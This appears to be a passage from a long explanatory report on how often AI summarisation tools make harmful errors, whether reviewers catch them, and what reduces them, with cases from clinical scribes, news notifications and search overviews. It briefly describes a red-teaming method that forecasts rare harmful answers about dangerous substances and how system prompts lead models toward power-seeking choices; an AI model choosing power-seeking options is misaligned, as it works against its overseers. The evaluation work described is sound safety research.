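3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relation between a score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
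4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000, for example, would reach.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict, for example, the highest flood in a century from shorter records. The line implies that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose a developer runs a summarisation tool many times on each of 1,000 documents and counts how often it drops a "not". In this invented example, one document in 100 causes the error in at least 0.1% of runs, and one in 1,000 causes it in at least 1%. If *p* is the share of runs with the error, −log *p* (using natural logarithms) has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each further factor of ten, one document in 10,000 will cause the error in at least 5% of runs, and one in 100,000 in at least 13%,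 even though the error was never common in the test.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer. They then used small samples of the queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were.

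The average error across all sizes was about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% reported earlier, the forecasts that missed were typically wrong by a factor of thousands. Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest.

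A second experiment was closer to what a developer of a summarisation tool would have to do. The researchers ran 10,000 queries at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked the answers for a keyword. From smaller samples, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time. In a third experiment, they forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points.

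None of these experiments involved summaries. A keyword search can quickly check for instructions about a particular chemical, but a program can't find a missing allergy as easily. If a judge with 97% specificity checked the outputs and its false alarms were random, every document would appear to have an elicitation probability of at least 3%, and the forecast would mostly reflect the judge's false alarms. The method also assumes that test queries and later ones come from the same source, so a hospital that started using its tool in a new department could not rely on an old forecast. The researchers checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude.

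### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling is another way to estimate the rate of rare failures. The tester picks inputs that are likely to cause the failure. To correct for this, the tester multiplies each result by the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Sampling by stratum is a simple case. In the test with 200 easy and 200 hard inputs, hard inputs made up half the sample but only 3% of real use, so each counts as 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06 of a summary. Each easy input counts as 0.97 / 0.5 = 1.94 summaries. The 40 hard failures and one easy failure add up to 40 × 0.06 + 1.94 = 4.34, and dividing by 400 gives 1.1% again.

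Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't need to find any failures. They tested very small language models, with one, two or four layers, on random sequences of tokens. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token. They ran each model about four billion times on each type of input to find tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

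The two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the rare token more likely. Activation extrapolation instead uses the numbers that the model computes just before it picks a token. The better version of this method splits each run's set of numbers into two parts, then combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 real runs into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

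Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the better extrapolation method. A simpler extrapolation method that fitted a normal distribution was barely better than always guessing the same value, which is roughly what plain sampling achieves. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Otherwise, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero, even if the risk is real.

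The extrapolation treats the two parts as independent, although the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same kind of setup, reports that this assumption mainly leads to overestimates. The paper proposes splitting a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined probability of one in a million.

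These experiments resemble summarisation even less than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues do. Wu and Hilton tested single-token outputs, whereas a summary with a serious omission can take countless forms. They also knew the exact probability of every input, but nobody knows exactly how likely a hospital is to receive a particular letter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids the second problem by estimating the risk for one query at a time. Its method alters a model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. A developer could in principle do the same for one difficult document, but only with access to the model's internal states.

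### One in seven million

Google's blog post *AI Overviews* reports that the company found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in every seven million unique queries that showed an AI Overview, its search summary. The post responded to errors such as one in May 2024, soon after the summaries launched in the United States, when an overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. PPC Land's *explaining ai overviews* dates the post to 30 May 2024 and attributes it to Liz Reid, then head of Search.

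This figure is very unlikely to have come from a random sample. By the 3/*n* bound, reviewers would have had to check 21 million overviews and find no violations. A judge with 97% specificity could not have replaced them, because it would wrongly flag about 210,000 sound overviews in every seven million. The post gives the figure right after describing how Google monitors feedback and external reports. If the violations came from those channels, the figure covers only violations that people noticed and reported, and the true rate could be much higher.

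The figure also covers only overviews that broke a policy, which Google describes as those with potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise violating content. The doctors' criteria described earlier were much broader, and by them 13% of the graded overviews in September 2026 made an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim. Those overviews answered health questions from a test set, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But the choice of questions alone can't explain a difference of almost a millionfold. Most of it probably reflects what each side counted as a failure and how thoroughly it checked.

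## Do readers and reviewers catch the errors?

Makers of summarisation tools often rely on people to catch mistakes. Doctors sign the notes that AI scribes draft, and police officers approve reports that software writes from body-camera recordings. Whether they can spot an error depends partly on what they have to compare the summary with. A doctor signing a note at the end of the day may have only their memory of the consultation.

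### Twenty summaries of a car accident

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) examines whether a faulty summary can change what people remember of an event they witnessed. It first looks at the errors AI tools make when summarising videos.

SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the method. The researchers used two 25-second animations made with the game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. The only important difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield (give way) sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised each video five times. The researchers prompted them to write a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation.

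Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 errors, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, a Czech news article, gives separate results for the two models.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Central details left out, on average | 52.1% | 51.1% |
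| Summaries with a critical inaccuracy | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summaries with invented content | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate when Vectara relaunched its leaderboard, but that test used text, while here the model also had to recognise what was happening in a video. The new results are therefore weak evidence of how well either model summarises a document. They also come from 20 attempts at almost the same scene, so the 95% figure can't be used to estimate how often video summaries in general leave out the main event.

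### What people remembered

In the second part, 328 people watched one of the two videos. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that gave either the right road sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions from their memory of the video. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

They remembered part of the scene, since 96.6% correctly answered whether it took place by day or at night. The summary did not mention the time of day, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*.

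How many people relied on the summary? For a rough estimate, suppose that each person either remembered the sign, followed the summary or guessed, and that half the guesses were right. Then:

- with the accurate summary, remembered + followed + ½ guessed = 83.6%;
- with the misleading summary, remembered + ½ guessed = 44.8%.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives about 39% who followed the summary. Since the three groups add up to 100%, about 28% remembered the sign and 33% guessed. TecnoAndroid's claim that the misleading text implanted a false memory in more than half of its readers is therefore probably too strong. About 55% of them answered wrongly, but some would have been wrong anyway.

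The 39% may also include people who never noticed the sign and believed the text. For them, the summary would have filled a gap in memory rather than changed a memory. In either case, a reviewer would approve a summary that named the wrong sign.

ChatGPT wrote the summaries, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written theirs and others that a professional transcriber had. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those who thought it was by an AI chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought it was by a person. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only about 80 people in each group, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The AI label clearly didn't solve the problem, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. TecnoAndroid also reports that neither people's trust in AI nor how often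 they used chatbots was related to how well they resisted the error.

### Would this happen outside the experiment?

The underlying effect is old. In 1978, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car accident and later gave some of them false information about a stop or yield sign. The false information reduced accuracy most when people received it just before the memory test. As Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* points out, the new study shows that AI summaries can be another source of a known kind of error, not that human memory has a new weakness.

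It also isn't limited to animations. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people answered questions about an article. Those who had discussed the article with a misleading chatbot had more false memories than any other group. This result may not fully apply to summaries, because MIT Media Lab, where the researchers work, reports that misleading chatbots produced more false memories than misleading text did.

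A better reason to doubt that the 39-point gap would apply to a doctor or a police officer is that a road sign in a short clip is a minor detail to someone with no stake in the accident. A doctor will probably remember a diagnosis better than that. But a dose, or the affected side of the body, is more like the road sign, because a plausible alternative can easily replace it.

Unlike reviewers, the participants also had to recall the video rather than correct the summary, and they could not rewatch the video. They read the text one sentence at a time and had to wait at least a second before continuing. They probably read more attentively than most people read a routine summary, but it's unclear whether this made the effect stronger or weaker.

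The study's memory experiment tested a detail that the researchers had deliberately replaced, whereas the most serious fault in the 20 summaries was the omission of the collision. The experiment therefore does not show whether people who read a summary without the collision would forget the collision or immediately notice that it was missing.

### Shoppers who saw only the summary

Readers who never see the source can catch only errors that look wrong without it. A University of California San Diego study of product reviews gives some idea of how much a change in tone can influence readers.

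Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.4% of cases, for example from positive to neutral. UC San Diego's own account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives the figure as 26.5%. The researchers then recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

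The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points. Readers of the summaries chose to buy about 60% more often. The sample of 70 people is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

How the researchers chose the reviews matters more. According to UC San Diego, they picked reviews whose summaries had drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), between 1.4% and 2.2% of the summaries of 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews turned a negative review into a positive one, depending on the model. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. The experiment therefore shows what an extreme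 change can do, and its result can't be combined with the 26.5% to estimate how much AI summaries affect sales.

The 26.5% probably doesn't refer to product reviews alone either, because the corresponding figure in the earlier version, 21.9%, is the average of about 20% for reviews and 24% for news interviews. Most of the models were also small, and one was GPT-3.5, so current tools may do better. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly connects the study's hallucination rate of about 60% with questions about products. That rate comes from a separate test in which models had to judge news from after their training.

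### When readers also have the source

Access to the source does help. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Everyone first saw each product's Amazon description. Half then saw the AI summary of customer reviews followed by some of the reviews, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. At each stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers had reversed the tone of some summaries while keeping the structure, for example by changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", so those summaries contradicted the reviews.

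In these conflicts, people sided more with the reviews than with the summary, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The summary had more influence when people read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries changed opinions more than positive ones did. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more, so people may understate how much they rely on a summary when asked.

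This seems to conflict with the accident study, where people saw the video first and many still followed the summary. One likely reason is that Wang's participants had just read the reviews, while those in the accident study were relying on a memory at least a day old. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wang's study also covered opinions about a product rather than a single fact. Still, it supports checking a summary against its source, and reading the source first where there is time. The next section looks at whether links and warnings in products get people to do so.

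### Professionals who approve drafts

Professionals know their subject, and many must check a draft before anyone uses it. They can easily spot some errors. TecnoAndroid describes an American police report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A wrong street or an invented warning to a suspect would be much harder to notice. The National quotes Eiger's worry that police forces may be using video summaries without testing them rigorously.

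Professionals seem to miss errors too. Alessa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and others in which experts accepted a language model's suggestions with little revision. In the preprint by Bergman and others, unaided clinicians found errors in far fewer AI notes than an automated reviewer did. The clinicians who checked the audit by Fox and colleagues confirmed almost every candidate error they were shown. These results suggest that clinicians recognise an error more readily when it is pointed out than when they have to find it themselves. A later section describes errors that patients noticed after clinicians had missed them.

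None of these results shows what share of serious errors professionals correct before they approve a draft, which is the most important figure for sign-off. The clinicians in the preprint were looking for errors as part of a study, and a busy doctor may look less carefully.

Time limits how carefully doctors can check notes. In the test by Croxford and others, a physician took ten minutes per summary. At that rate, checking 20 notes a day would take more than three hours. Most scribe notes are probably quicker to check, but a doctor who uses a scribe to save time can't repeat the work of writing the note, and so will have to skim some of it.

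### What a signature is worth

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a scribe writes 10,000 notes in a year, of which 200 contain one serious omission and another 100 contain one serious unsupported claim. Doctors correct 80% of the unsupported claims but only half of the omissions, which are harder to see.

| | Faulty drafts | Corrected | Still faulty after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 100 | 80 | 20 |
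| Omissions | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 180 | 120 |

The doctors' review is worthwhile because it removes 60% of the serious errors, but 1.2% of the signed notes are still faulty. Most of those omit something that the next reader will have no reason to look for. To reduce the rate to one in 1,000 by review alone, the doctors would have to correct about 97% of the faulty drafts.

A better tool may help less than its makers expect. If an update reduced the number of faulty drafts from 300 to 200, the doctors might find fewer mistakes and start to check less carefully. If they then corrected only 40% of the faulty drafts, 120 would still get through, as before. Nobody would notice this from the doctors' edits, because doctors make fewer corrections both when the tool improves and when they stop reading closely. A hospital that treats unedited drafts as correct will therefore overestimate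 its tool's accuracy.

How the doctor checks probably matters as well. If the accident study applies to clinics, a doctor who compares a draft only with memory may come to remember the consultation as the draft describes it. It would be safer to write down the diagnosis, doses and allergies before opening the draft, then compare these notes with the draft and check any disagreement in the transcript, if the tool keeps one. This adds work but gives the doctor a way to notice omissions.

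A hospital could test its own sign-off the way researchers test detectors, by mixing clean drafts with ones that contain planted errors, including omissions, and counting what its doctors change during a normal shift. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points at most, which is enough to distinguish doctors who catch nearly everything from doctors who catch half. Repeating the test on busy and quiet days would show whether workload makes a large difference.

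## What reduces harmful summaries?

Reviewers miss errors, so the makers of a tool need to stop as many as possible from reaching them. They can change what the model receives, how it writes the summary, what happens to the draft and what the reader sees. Researchers have tested measures at each stage, mostly in small experiments, and some that sounded sensible made the summaries worse.

### Supplying missing context

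Fox and colleagues audited AI scribes and found that they invented names, sexes and dates when a patient record could have supplied the correct ones. Excluding these errors from the count lowered the share of faulty notes by about a fifth. Singha Roy and colleagues tested extra context directly and found that providing full documents along with more specific instructions more than halved the share of overstated conclusions.

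Giving a tool more text can also make its summaries less accurate. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested two methods that correct summaries using evidence from search engines. One method worked better with the short snippets on the results page than with longer passages from the articles, which were often irrelevant. When this method used Bing, a language-model judge scored its corrected summaries 60 out of 100 for factuality with snippets and 50 with passages. An AI scribe may therefore be more accurate when given the patient's medication list than when given the whole record.

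Context mainly prevents invented details and wrong guesses. It doesn't help when a tool overlooks something it already has, as Epic's tool did with the kidney transplant assessment. Adding context also takes more computing, gives the tool access to confidential data and lets old errors in the record into the new note.

### Changing the instructions

Asgari and colleagues changed GPT-4's instructions and workflow step by step, and doctors counted the errors in 25 notes for each version. The table shows three of their comparisons.

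| Change | Major unsupported claims | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific writing rules and a new template | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Writing rules and fixed headings, for notes in a format that record systems can read | 4 → 3 (including minor ones) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |
| Listing the facts first, then writing the note from the list | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |

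In the first comparison, the old prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death" and had to be 100% accurate. The new one dropped those phrases and told the model to include every symptom that the doctor had asked about and the patient did not have, state whether the patient had any drug allergies, give each medicine's dose and frequency, and write "unknown" if the transcript did not give a problem's status. Both prompts forbade the model to add anything. The specific rules probably caused the improvement, which fits the earlier finding that a general request to avoid inaccuracies backfired. But the template also changed, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

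The rules mainly reduced omissions. The drop from four major unsupported claims to one could easily be chance, because five errors would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time even if the two prompts were equally good. The falls in omissions are harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers wrote the later prompts after seeing the earlier ones' errors on largely the same consultations, so the later prompts may work less well for other patients.

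A better prompt costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to check that it is better. Asgari and colleagues paid two doctors £5 each per note, which comes to about £250 for each version of the prompt, plus the time of the senior clinicians who reviewed the results.

The third change, having the model list the facts before writing the note, shows why such checks are necessary. Major unsupported claims rose sixfold and major omissions almost doubled, even though listing the facts first helps a detector find omissions (see the earlier section). One possible reason is that the model wrote the note from the list and not from the conversation. A fact missing from the list could not get into the note, and a short answer such as "no" may be hard to interpret without its question. The team also tried a new template-driven method, which produced more major unsupported claims and minor omissions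 than the best prompt in the first comparison.

### Choosing and training the model

Choosing a more capable model may not make summaries more faithful. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models write take-home instructions for patients from accounts of their hospital stays. Clinicians who didn't know which model wrote each text counted 36 errors for GPT-5 and 29 for Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the larger model is safer.

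In contrast, *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* found that when models extracted evidence from papers about microbes and cancer, unsupported claims were rare and came mostly from smaller models. Omissions were more common. The task's fixed templates and explicit definitions may have helped, although the researchers infer this from the low error rates. The ranking of models seems to depend on the task, so a buyer would have to compare models on their own documents.

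Seethakantha and colleagues then tried several ways to make the Llama model more faithful. The table separates statements unsupported by the hospital account from statements that contradicted it.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Training on clinicians' own instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revising its own draft without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
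| Revising its draft with a detector's findings | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on pairs of original and revised drafts | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training the model to imitate clinicians made its texts more fluent but nearly doubled the number of errors. This is probably because clinicians know things about their patients that are not in the account, and the model learned to add such details without having the information. Training on expert summaries therefore does not reliably prevent errors. The models that summarised stroke reports in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* were also fine-tuned and still hallucinated often.

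Preference training, the last method in the table, starts with a detector that marks doubtful statements in a draft. The model revises the draft and the detector checks it again, until nothing is flagged or a set number of rounds is over. Training on pairs of original drafts and their final revisions then makes the model more likely to write the revision and less likely to write the original. This training uses no human labels.

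This training roughly halved the number of errors, but only by removing unsupported statements. The number of contradictions did not change, so they made up more than half of the remaining errors. In two smaller models, the same training reduced errors from 26 to 13 and from 15 to 13, as counted by a single clinician. The study did not count omissions, so a model could have scored better by writing less. This is less likely because clinicians' ratings for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5.

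Preference training takes computing power and access to the model's parameters, which customers of commercial models often lack. Once trained, the model needs no extra time per summary. But it learns from the detector's mistakes. If the detector often flags correct statements about allergies, the model may learn to leave allergies out.

### Checking and rewriting the draft

Revising a draft with a detector's findings, which left 22 errors instead of 29, doesn't require any training. That reduction could be due to chance, so the method needs larger tests. Most verify-and-rewrite methods work in a similar way:

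1. Split the draft into claims, or write questions that would expose an error in it.
2. Look for evidence on each.
3. Compare the draft with the evidence.
4. Rewrite the parts that fail.

Vladika and colleagues tested two such methods on news summaries from SummEdits, a benchmark in which small changes to a correct summary introduce errors. They scored how strongly the rewritten summary contradicted the correct one, from 0 to 100. The average score was 40 to 42 when the model checked claims against its own memory, 30 to 41 when it used search results, and 18 or 19 when it used the original article. This is encouraging for summarisation tools, because they already have the source.

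Of the two methods, RARR had six examples of corrections in its prompt and mostly made small edits, while Chain-of-Verification had no examples and often replaced the summary with something else. In one case, an altered summary credited biologists instead of astronomers with using a new image from the James Webb Space Telescope. Chain-of-Verification detected the mistake, but its new version was mostly a general description of the telescope's purpose. In another case, its version included both a statement that the head of the start-up Ozy Media had been arrested and a later statement that there was no information about his arrest. Twenty-five people compared ten summaries and preferred RARR's versions.

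*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that checks each claim in a summary against the article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two language models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1, and the system rewrites the claim only if the average rating is above 0.5. A rating of 1 from one model therefore doesn't trigger a rewrite if the other model's rating is 0.

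In a test on 100 SummEdits summaries, the system left all 43 sound ones unchanged but raised the average factuality score of the 57 faulty ones only from 67 to 69. Sound summaries scored 99, so a two-point gain is about equivalent to fully repairing four of the 57. When a different model handled the rewriting, the system made no edits.

Xie and Ni nevertheless report a factuality score of 82, compared with 60 for RARR. They took the 60 from Vladika's paper and did not run RARR on their own 100 summaries, which already scored 81 before correction. They also report that three people rated the reliability of 50 summaries an average of 0.36 points higher after correction, on a five-point scale. That is hard to reconcile with so few edits. If the system had changed one summary in 20, each changed summary would have had to gain about seven points.

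The check took about a minute per summary, which would be acceptable for a hospital letter but not for a notification. Using a search engine may also cost money. Vladika and colleagues give prices of $5 per 1,000 queries for Google and $10 for Bing, and one summary can need several queries.

### A panel of models for cancer research

In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) checked summaries of cancer research without rewriting them. Ten models summarised abstracts, mainly on prostate cancer. Five models then voted separately on whether the abstract supported each fact in a summary, and a fact counted as a hallucination if at least three rejected it. By this standard, 9.6% of the facts in the models' scientific summaries were hallucinations.

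The panel rejected 40.6% of the facts in plain-language summaries that people had written. The writers had probably added background for lay readers, and the panel had only the papers' titles and abstracts to check it against, so it would have rejected correct explanations as well as errors. These summaries also covered other papers, so the figure doesn't show that people are less reliable.

The panel agreed most with the experts, at 0.67, when a fact needed approval from four of the five models. Agreement was lower between individual experts, at 0.43 in the main set of summaries, and between individual models, at 0.40. Requiring more models to approve a fact also let fewer hallucinations through. Voting seems to correct some of the individual models' mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

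Voting on the study's 19,646 facts took almost 100,000 verdicts. Stenzl and colleagues want a way to decide which summaries need the full panel. A detector that uses fewer resources than the panel could do this by sending it only the doubtful cases.

None of these checks tests for missing facts. Stenzl and colleagues asked experts to rank three summaries of the same abstract by relevance, two of which had been deliberately made worse by removing important information or adding irrelevant details. The experts' agreement was only 0.11, barely above chance. If experts can't agree on which summary has the right content, it is hard to use their judgements to train a second model to restore what is missing.

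A second pass can even create an omission. In the earlier example, the summary of the carer's message stated that Mrs Hale "has missed some of her heart tablets", but the carer had written that she may have. Deleting the sentence would remove the false claim, but it would also leave the doctor unaware that she may have missed tablets. Changing "has" to "may have" is better, but depends on the model rewriting the sentence correctly. None of the studies in this section compared deleting with rewriting.

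### Quotations, links and warnings

Quoting the source is the simplest way for a tool to avoid changing its meaning. It also makes errors easier to notice, because an ordinary program can check that each quotation matches the original word for word. This prevents invented statements and lost qualifiers within the quoted passage, but it makes the summary longer and does not stop the tool from leaving out other important passages.

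Links to the relevant passage help readers check for unsupported claims and distortions, but only if the passage contains the claim. In Oumi's test of Google's overviews, it often did not. The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that reading the source helps people, but the experiment showed participants the reviews directly, whereas a link has to be opened first.

Stenzl and colleagues propose a more specific display, which would show the original abstract beside the summary and mark each fact on which the models disagreed. Readers could accept or reject each marked fact. This would point them to a few doubtful statements, so they wouldn't have to check everything. The researchers haven't tested the display on readers, who might take the absence of a mark as proof that a statement is correct.

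A general warning is easier to add but gives the reader nothing specific to check. In the accident experiment, telling people that an AI had written the misleading summary did not clearly help them choose the right road sign. Neither this experiment nor the shopping one measured how many people open a link or act on a warning in everyday use.

### When to show no summary

A tool can withhold summaries that a detector flags and show the source instead. In the earlier example of 10,000 summaries and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, if all 100 faulty summaries were harmful, the tool would withhold 387 summaries, 297 of them sound. Ten harmful summaries would still get through, or about one in 960 of those shown.

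The tool withholds 3.3 sound summaries for each harmful one it withholds. This is worthwhile if a harmful summary does more than 3.3 times as much damage as a sound one does good. That is almost certainly true of advice about medicines, because a reader whose summary is withheld loses only the time it takes to read the source.

As the summarisation tool gets better, the detector withholds more sound summaries for each harmful one it catches. If only ten of the 10,000 summaries were harmful, the same detector would withhold nine of them and 300 sound ones, or about 33 sound summaries for each harmful one. This ratio also rises when the errors are hard to detect. If the 100 harmful summaries all had omissions and the detector did only as well as the single prompt that listed and checked facts in clinical notes, it would withhold 37 of them and 614 sound ones, and let the other 63 through.

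A tool can withhold fewer sound summaries by using the detector only on inputs where errors are common. The tool in an earlier example fails on 0.5% of easy inputs and on 20% of hard ones, which make up 3% of its work. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 of its summaries, assuming that every failure is harmful and that the tool uses the detector with 90% sensitivity.

| What the tool withholds | Harmful withheld | Sound withheld | Harmful shown |
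|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged summary | 98 | 297 | 11 |
| Flagged summaries of hard inputs | 54 | 7 | 55 |
| All summaries of hard inputs | 60 | 240 | 49 |

Using a detector to check only the hard inputs prevents half of the harmful summaries and withholds only seven sound ones. Withholding the summaries of all hard inputs prevents slightly more harmful summaries and needs no detector, but it also withholds 240 sound ones.

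A tool could also withhold individual statements. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* suggests giving each statement a confidence score and withholding statements that score below a threshold, though the researchers did not test this. This approach would keep more of the summary, but like any deletion, it could remove the only mention of something important.

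### Apple's news summaries

Apple first responded to the false BBC headlines by promising to label its summaries more clearly. At that point, only a small icon, an arrow with two lines of text, showed that Apple's software had written the summaries. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* said the planned label was ultimately not a solution. It argued, without giving figures, that very few users check AI output even when instructed to in the small print.

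In January 2025 Apple switched off AI notification summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. According to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*, people turning summaries on for the first time also saw a notice that the feature was still in testing and might produce unexpected results. *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* (Brome, 2025) adds that Apple put the remaining summaries in italics and made it easier to switch them off for individual apps. Apple later brought news summaries back with warnings.

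The suspension prevented every kind of error in news summaries by removing the summaries, so readers also lost the accurate ones. The italics and the notice did not change what the model wrote, so they could help only if readers became more careful.

MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) notes that summaries stayed on for other kinds of apps. These had the same weakness. heise online mentions that the software summarised a private message about a hard hike as a suicide. A publisher can complain about a false news headline, but usually only the recipient sees a false summary of a private message.

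Apple might have kept some of the benefit with a narrower measure, such as summarising only one story at a time. Morrison writes in *Apple Intelligence will make a major change to notifications* that problems tended to arise when the software combined several stories. The false headlines about Mangione and Netanyahu both came from notifications that condensed three stories. However, no published test has measured how many errors summarising stories individually would have prevented.

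None of these reports gives an error rate from before or after Apple's changes, or measures whether users noticed the italics or read the notice. News summaries could not mislead anyone while they were off, but it is unknown whether the warnings on the later version make people check a headline.

### Google's liver-test summaries

Google removed much less, taking down some of the overviews that the Guardian had criticised, as Gregory (2026) reported on 12 January in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. The removals covered searches for the normal range of liver blood tests and liver function tests, where the overviews had ignored differences between patients. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google acted on specific phrases rather than on health searches in general. Google did not comment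 on individual removals but told reporters that it acts when overviews lack context, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

Blocking a phrase inconveniences users very little, because almost all other searches still show an overview. But people can ask the same question in many ways. The Guardian found that "lft reference range", which uses the abbreviation for liver function test, still produced an overview. According to Storyboard18, none of the reworded searches produced one when checked a few hours after the Guardian's report. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, so users could get a generated answer with one more click.

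Those checks are the closest thing to a measurement of the effect, but they show only whether an overview appeared, not whether people found better information without it or whether the answers in AI Mode included the missing context. Agnoli and colleagues tested Google's health overviews in September 2026, but without a comparable figure from before January, we can't tell whether the overviews had become safer by then.

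## How are tools monitored after release, and who answers for errors?

To know whether a fix has worked, someone has to measure the tool the same way before and after the fix. Regular measurement is useful even when nobody is fixing anything, because results from before the release may no longer apply once suppliers replace the underlying model, hospitals change what the tool can read, or users find new purposes for it.

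### What two hospitals tracked

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine monitors ChatEHR, its own tool for asking questions about a patient's record. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025, and users ran 23,000 sessions in the first three months. They asked for summaries most often.

Stanford logs response times, failures and costs, and users can rate any answer thumbs up or down. The team also used an automatic method adapted from VeriFact, the fact-checking system described earlier, to check the summaries in a 10% sample of sessions. They estimate that a summary contains, on average, 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradict it).

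That is 2.3 errors per summary, but some of them may be the checker's mistakes. If a summary has 30 claims and the checker wrongly rejects one sound claim in 20, it will report about 1.5 errors in an error-free summary. The two averages also don't separate serious errors from trivial ones, and leave out omissions.

For fixed tasks, such as a summary before each appointment, Stanford keeps a set of patient records with answers that clinicians have approved. The team retests the tool on this set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. It also fetches some of the records again from time to time to check whether the tool still receives the right data. Shah and colleagues found such benchmarks insufficient for the chat interface, where nobody knows in advance what users will ask.

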